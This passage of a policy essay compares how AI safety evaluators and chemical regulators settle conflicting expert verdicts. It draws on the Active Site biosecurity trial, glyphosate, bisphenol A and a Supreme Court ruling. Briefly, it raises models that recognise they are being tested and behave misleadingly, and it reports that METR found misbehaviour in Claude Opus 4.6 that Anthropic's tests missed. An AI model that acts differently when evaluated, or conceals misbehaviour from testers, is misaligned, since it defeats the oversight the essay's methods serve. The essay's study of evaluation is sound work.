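The Belfer Center study cannot distinguish this possibility from complete neglect, and neither can anyone else who relies on public information. This is a good argument for making companies reply in public. A reply would show whether the company disputed the finding, accepted it but considered the risk tolerable, or fixed the problem.

Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings (about 19%) had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in fields such as food, medicine and aviation.

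The study deserves the same scrutiny as the evaluations it covers. Classifying findings as unfavourable and responses as proportionate requires judgement, and people who favour stronger regulation might judge differently from people who work for a developer. One of the four researchers, Stephen Casper, had argued in 2025 that governments should require more information from AI companies. Readers therefore have reason to check a sample of the classifications, but not to dismiss the result.

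### How to measure the effect of money and access

In medicine and chemicals, researchers have compared the results of company-funded studies with those of other studies. METR's reviews, the embedded assessments and the Belfer Center's study document who has an interest in an AI evaluation and who can edit the report, but they do not measure whether funding affects the results. Whether these interests change verdicts, and in which direction, can so far only be inferred from other fields.

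A proper measurement of bias from developer control would compare two groups of evaluations of the same model, for the same ability, at about the same time. One group would come from developers or from evaluators whose reports a developer could veto, and the other from evaluators free of such control. Researchers would have to analyse hazard and risk verdicts separately, because if developers exaggerate what their models can do and understate the remaining risk, the two biases could cancel out in an average.

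The study would also need to be fairly large. Suppose that 60% of independent evaluations reach a favourable verdict, and that a developer's control raises this to 76%, about the size of the effect in drug trials. By the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.16² ≈ 130.

The Belfer Center's collection of 449 reports suggests that enough evaluations exist for some comparison. But all of them come from outside the companies, so they would be more useful for comparing outside evaluators who worked under a veto with those who did not. Even then, evaluators with privileged access may examine different things from those who test a public product. The same problem arose with bisphenol A, where industry and governments funded different kinds of study.

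An experiment would avoid much of this. A developer could give two similar teams the same model and the same access, then randomly choose which team's report it may edit. Both teams would record their pass marks in advance and give their first drafts to a third party. If the edited reports were consistently milder than their first drafts, the difference would show the effect of the editing.

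## Choose a way to settle the disagreement or to live with it

Some disagreements are not worth settling because they don't change the decision. Suppose a company will add safeguards to a model if the probability of danger exceeds 1%, and withhold the model if it exceeds 17%. If one evaluator estimates 3% and another 12%, the company should add the safeguards and release the model, whoever is right. If the estimates are 12% and 25%, the company should release the model according to the first but withhold it according to the second, so someone has to resolve the disagreement or decide which estimate to act on.

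Regulators have several procedures for settling such disagreements or living with them, and people in AI have begun to build their own. Which one will help depends on why the bodies disagree.

### Require a joint explanation

Under Article 30 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, EFSA must watch for conflicts between its opinions and those of other bodies that do similar work. When it finds one, it must contact the other body, and the two must share their information and try to agree. If they can't, they must publish a joint report. The article's current text requires this report to explain the disputed points, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method.

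EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) went through an earlier version of this procedure over bisphenol A. They met in November 2022, and their report, which EMA published the next year, concluded that it was "not possible to achieve convergence". But they did narrow their disagreement to two questions: what evidence can link an early change in an animal's body to human illness, and how to calculate a safe exposure. EFSA published a similar document with BfR.

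EU law now also lets the European Commission ask ECHA to propose an official classification when EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the criteria for a hazard such as cancer. In serious controversies, the Commission can have EFSA order new studies to verify the disputed evidence. A referral to ECHA would not have helped with bisphenol A, because the agencies disagreed about a daily intake, or with glyphosate, because IARC is not an EU body.

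A joint explanation is most useful when outsiders can't tell where two verdicts diverge. Neither body has to change its mind, so each may just restate its own guidelines, and then the explanation fails. It can also be slow. The joint report on bisphenol A came more than a year after EFSA published its draft in December 2021. The MEP Jutta Paulus proposed a six-month deadline for such reports in *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, but the current text has none.

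Even six months would be slow for AI, where developers released four leading models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. But AI companies and evaluators could write something much shorter. METR already shows Anthropic its reviews before publication, so the two could add a signed page listing what they still disagree about and why.

### Pool the evidence

Two bodies that disagree because they have different evidence can try to pool it. On 22 September 2026, EPA and the US health department agreed to share information on glyphosate, identify gaps and coordinate new research. According to Neeley, a joint working group will include scientists from EPA, NIEHS, the National Cancer Institute, the FDA and other agencies. It will focus on commercial products and their surfactants, the health of people who use them at work, the amount of glyphosate in people's bodies, and residues in food.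 These choices are sensible because they cover much of what critics found missing from EPA's earlier assessment.

The research may come too late for the assessment that EPA expects to finish in early 2027. Even a two-year rat study started on the day of the agreement would not end until September 2028. The health department can contribute existing data and expertise sooner, but it can't make EPA accept its interpretation of the data. EPA keeps sole authority over pesticide registration, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would weigh the department's work like any other evidence. Borst (2026), in *RFK Jr. pouring ‘huge amounts of money’ into glyphosate studies*, had already reported in April that the department's new research would not necessarily change how EPA regulates the weedkiller.

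Pooling evidence will also do little to settle the disagreement if the bodies already share the evidence and weigh it differently, as they did with the extra mouse studies of glyphosate. When EPA releases its new assessment, the public will be able to comment on its conclusions, so critics can at least challenge how the agency weighed the shared evidence.

Cotra reports that people have tried to set up private sharing of evidence between AI companies and found it very difficult, partly for legal reasons, so competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. The closest thing AI has to a shared record of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report, which has about a hundred expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and its writers also publish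 shorter updates because a yearly report goes out of date so quickly.

The International AI Safety Report is a good starting point for officials who would otherwise rely on the company or campaigner they spoke to most recently. It can't settle whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Because a hundred people wrote it, its wording may also be a compromise they could all accept, which can hide the disagreements a reader most needs to know about.

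Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. This would let companies copy safety methods that work elsewhere, and would bring in outside scientists, who gain less from faster AI progress than company employees do. It would also help people judge the evaluators, because an investigation that is incompetent or too friendly to the company is easier to spot when everyone can see what it relied on. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title, which is that giving an evaluator access to a company doesn't give outsiders a reason to believe the result.

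Publication works best when outsiders have the skill to check the evidence and can do so before the next model replaces the one in question, and it fails when the important parts are secret. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a long account of its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks careful readers could interpret that report about as well as METR's staff. They could not do the same with METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which was heavily redacted.

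### Agree on the report and the decision rule before the test

Many disputes about AI evaluations arise because developers leave out details readers need. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for benchmarks that test chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and they provide a three-page template.

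Under the standard, developers should report basic facts such as the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test, and how well people did on the same questions. Developers should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down beforehand. Finally, they should predict how well models will do in the near future, state how much time they had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

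Such reports would have answered several complaints from 2025, including those about Google DeepMind's missing human scores and OpenAI's unstated threshold for o3.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could follow it perfectly while describing an easy test that shows nothing about real attacks. The standard is also voluntary, and its first version is mainly for benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on trials that measure uplift.

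Some details would help attackers, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would then add a statement to the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends withholding details that could enable misuse. Withholding these details is reasonable, but readers then have to trust the third party. If two evaluators disagree about a secret test, they should ideally show it to the same third party, which can at least say whether they are describing the same thing.

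A decision rule fixed in advance also prevents developers from choosing convenient results. Suppose that a model is exactly at a capability threshold, so that each test has a 50% chance of putting it below. If a developer runs four independent tests, the chance that at least one will look reassuring is

1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 94%.

If the developer publishes only that test, readers learn almost nothing.

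EU food law tries to stop companies from withholding studies. Companies must tell EFSA about every study they commission to support an application, including which laboratory will do it and the planned dates. If a company later omits one without a valid reason, its application is invalid. The company can resubmit with the missing study, but EFSA must then wait six months before it starts checking whether the new application is valid. AI has no similar register of studies. A government institute could keep one in confidence, so that developers wouldn't reveal their unreleased models to rivals.

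People who expect to argue about a test's result should agree on a rule before the test. The main danger is an inconclusive result, which Active Site's researchers got even though they had chosen their main measure in advance. The rule should therefore cover that case, for example by keeping existing safeguards until someone runs a larger trial. For AI, it should also specify when the result no longer applies, such as when the developer releases a stronger model or someone finds a better way to use the old one.

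### Show forecasters the results and one another's estimates

Some disagreements are about numbers that nobody can measure, such as the probability of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether new evidence could bring such estimates closer together. Before the Active Site trial reported its results, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It asked them how likely people were to accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

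The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers covered a range of

1% / 0.005% = 200 times.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a much narrower range.

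This is encouraging, because people who disagree about a catastrophe often seem unable to influence one another. But the forecasters saw the trial's results and the other forecasts at the same time, so they may have learned from the trial, or they may have moved towards the rest of the group to avoid being outliers. Twelve people also dropped out, and if they held extreme views, the range would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind. The institute could separate these explanations by surveying everyone after they saw the trial's results, and again after they saw the other forecasts.

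A group can also agree and still be wrong. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI users to complete the core tasks, and the virologists expected 40%, but only 5.2% did. If everyone had agreed on 27%, their forecast would still have been about five times the actual rate.

This method suits bodies that accept the same facts but disagree about how likely an event is. It fails if people defer to the most confident member of the group, so they should write down their estimates before they see anyone else's. They should also date their estimates about AI. The forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis of the trial, and some might answer differently now.

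### Let a court or regulator decide whose verdict binds

Sometimes people need one rule before scientists agree. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that EPA's verdict on glyphosate determines what Roundup's label must say about cancer, but the court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. Monsanto argued that federal law did not allow Missouri to require one.

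The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that states can generally regulate pesticides more strictly than EPA, but the law bars them from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides agreed that a duty to warn, which people enforce by suing for damages, counts as a state requirement, but they disagreed about what the federal requirement was.

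Seven of the nine justices sided with Monsanto. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that EPA has to check a pesticide's label before it registers the product, and that the manufacturer must then use that label until EPA approves or requires a change. The approved label is therefore a federal requirement. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so a state rule that required one was different from the federal requirement and was invalid. The majority also relied on a 2008 case in which the court treated the FDA's approval of a medical device in the same way.

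In dissent, Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that the federal requirement is the law's own ban on selling a pesticide without necessary and adequate warnings, and that Missouri's rule adds nothing because it requires the same thing. By law, EPA's registration of a product is only "prima facie evidence" that the label complies, which better evidence can overturn. The majority replied that this provision concerns penalties that EPA itself imposes, and relied on the government's assurance that EPA does not punish companies for using an approved label. Jackson countered that in 1999 EPA approved a Roundup label, then fined Monsanto because the product could leak onto people who followed the directions.

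Jackson and the majority also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without EPA's approval. Jackson found at least six occasions when EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval, and one of those manufacturers belonged to Bayer, Monsanto's owner. The majority thought EPA's rules require approval for such a warning, but added that the answer didn't matter because, even if Monsanto was free to add the warning, EPA had not required it.

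The majority's reasoning would apply equally to a label that EPA had approved by mistake, so correcting a mistake depends mainly on EPA. The majority pointed out that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, that EPA must review each pesticide at least every 15 years, and that anyone can petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. Jackson thought lawsuits also help, because they encourage companies to look for dangers and they uncover information. The history of glyphosate supports this view, since the emails about ghostwriting became public through lawsuits over Roundup.

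The ruling does not end all such lawsuits. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects claims about defective design, negligent testing, fraud or broken warranties to continue, and a state can still ban a pesticide. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports that the House had already removed a provision requiring uniform pesticide labels from a farm bill, and that one House member promised a bill to end pesticide companies' protection from liability.

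A binding decision makes most sense when companies and the public need a single rule and can't wait for agreement. But people may treat the winning body as correct just because it has authority. EPA's reassessment matters more after the ruling, because a mistake in the reassessment could keep a needed warning off every bottle of Roundup in the country.

AI models don't need a US agency's approval before release, so American courts have no equivalent of EPA's label to enforce. If Congress required approval, the agency responsible would need to publish its reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises a White House evaluation framework that would reportedly keep secret its criteria, its evaluators and the reasoning behind its results. Some secrecy is necessary in tests for biological weapons, but people can't correct a binding verdict if they don't know what it is based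 on.

### What does not carry over from chemicals

Experience with chemicals gives little reason to hope that better procedures will end disagreement. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that by the early 1980s, US agencies were producing very different estimates of risk from the same studies. The National Research Council's four steps for risk assessment let the agencies argue more clearly, but they still disagree about how to estimate harm at low doses.

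A government can also change a verdict by changing the assumptions that assessors use when evidence is lacking. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. The essay criticizes the order for citing no supporting evidence. AI evaluators rely on similar assumptions, such as which existing tools are the right comparison for a model, so they should publish their reasons when they change one.

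The essay also explains that procedures used for chemicals may not suit AI, because the number of chemicals that need regulating is large but reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying. EFSA and another agency could spend two years agreeing on a limit for an additive and then use that limit for decades, but if METR and Anthropic took two years to agree about a model, few people would still be using it by then.

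They would do better to agree on a method that they can apply to many models. But a method can stop working too, once models recognise that they are being tested. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because a rat can't deliberately hide a chemical's effects. Apollo Research (2026) recommends giving outside evaluators deeper access to models, including to their internal workings. Apollo carries out evaluations, so it has an interest in such access, but the recommendation makes sense if a model's behaviour in tests can be misleading.

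Before two AI evaluators count their agreement as confirmation, they should check whether the model could have recognised both their tests.

### The case against forcing agreement

Two bodies that use different methods can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose that each of two evaluators fails to notice a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

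of the time. If someone persuades them to use the same method and they then make the same mistakes, the figure goes back to 20%.

This has already happened on a small scale. METR found misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own tests had missed. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial found mistakes in participants' choice of DNA that were not visible in the original records.

A second opinion also produces more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly raises the alarm about 10% of harmless models, at least one of them will do so for

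1 − 0.9² = 19%

of harmless models. It would be a mistake to withhold a model whenever either evaluator objected. A single objection is often better treated as a reason to run another test, unless the possible harm is so large that waiting for the test would be reckless.

Permanent disagreement also lets people choose whichever verdict suits them. Monsanto has cited EPA for years, while the lawyers suing the company have cited IARC. Governments can limit this by deciding in advance which body's verdict counts for a particular decision, while leaving the other free to publish its objections. Similarly, EFSA's panels decide by majority but must record minority opinions.

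So making expert bodies explain their disagreement is usually better than making them agree. They should standardise what they report so that outsiders can compare their work, but keep some variety in how they test.

### A form for recording a disagreement

The one-page form below uses the example of what the Active Site trial shows about current AI models. Neither team has completed such a form, so the last three entries, apart from the forecasts, are suggestions.

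| Entry | Example: the Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| Date and expiry | December 2026. Review in June 2027, or sooner if someone runs a similar trial with newer models. |
| Verdicts | Hong and colleagues: AI "did not substantially increase" novices' success. Rodriguez and colleagues: a new trial with better models could find more uplift. |
| Question each team answered | Hong and colleagues: how much did the models of mid-2025 help? Rodriguez and colleagues: why did they not help more, and do newer models make the same mistakes? |
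| A question for both | Would the best models of late 2026 at least double novices' success at the core tasks? |
| Shared evidence | 4 of 77 AI users and 5 of 76 other participants completed the core tasks. |
| Evidence only one team used | Rodriguez and colleagues compared the old models' advice on DNA with that of 2026 models. |
| Weighing | The trial had too few people to detect a doubling. Better advice might not lead to more success in the laboratory. |
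| Burden of proof | The trial can reassure a body that worries only about a fivefold increase from 2025 models, but not one that worries about a doubling. |
| Interests | Active Site could benefit from demand for more trials. SecureBio, which took part in the reanalysis, evaluates models for Anthropic. |
| What would settle it | A trial of 2026 models with about 250 people in each group and a decision rule fixed in advance. |
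| Predictions | After seeing the first results, the median forecaster expected 7% of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. |
| What to do meanwhile | Do not cite the trial as evidence that current models are safe, or as evidence that they are dangerous. |

In this case, filling in the form removes most of the conflict, because the two teams were asking about different models. The remaining question would be expensive to answer. The original trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each, so a trial with 500 people would cost roughly

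500 × $12,400 = $6.2 million.

That is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a leading AI company, and the result could affect how tightly every such company restricts its models.
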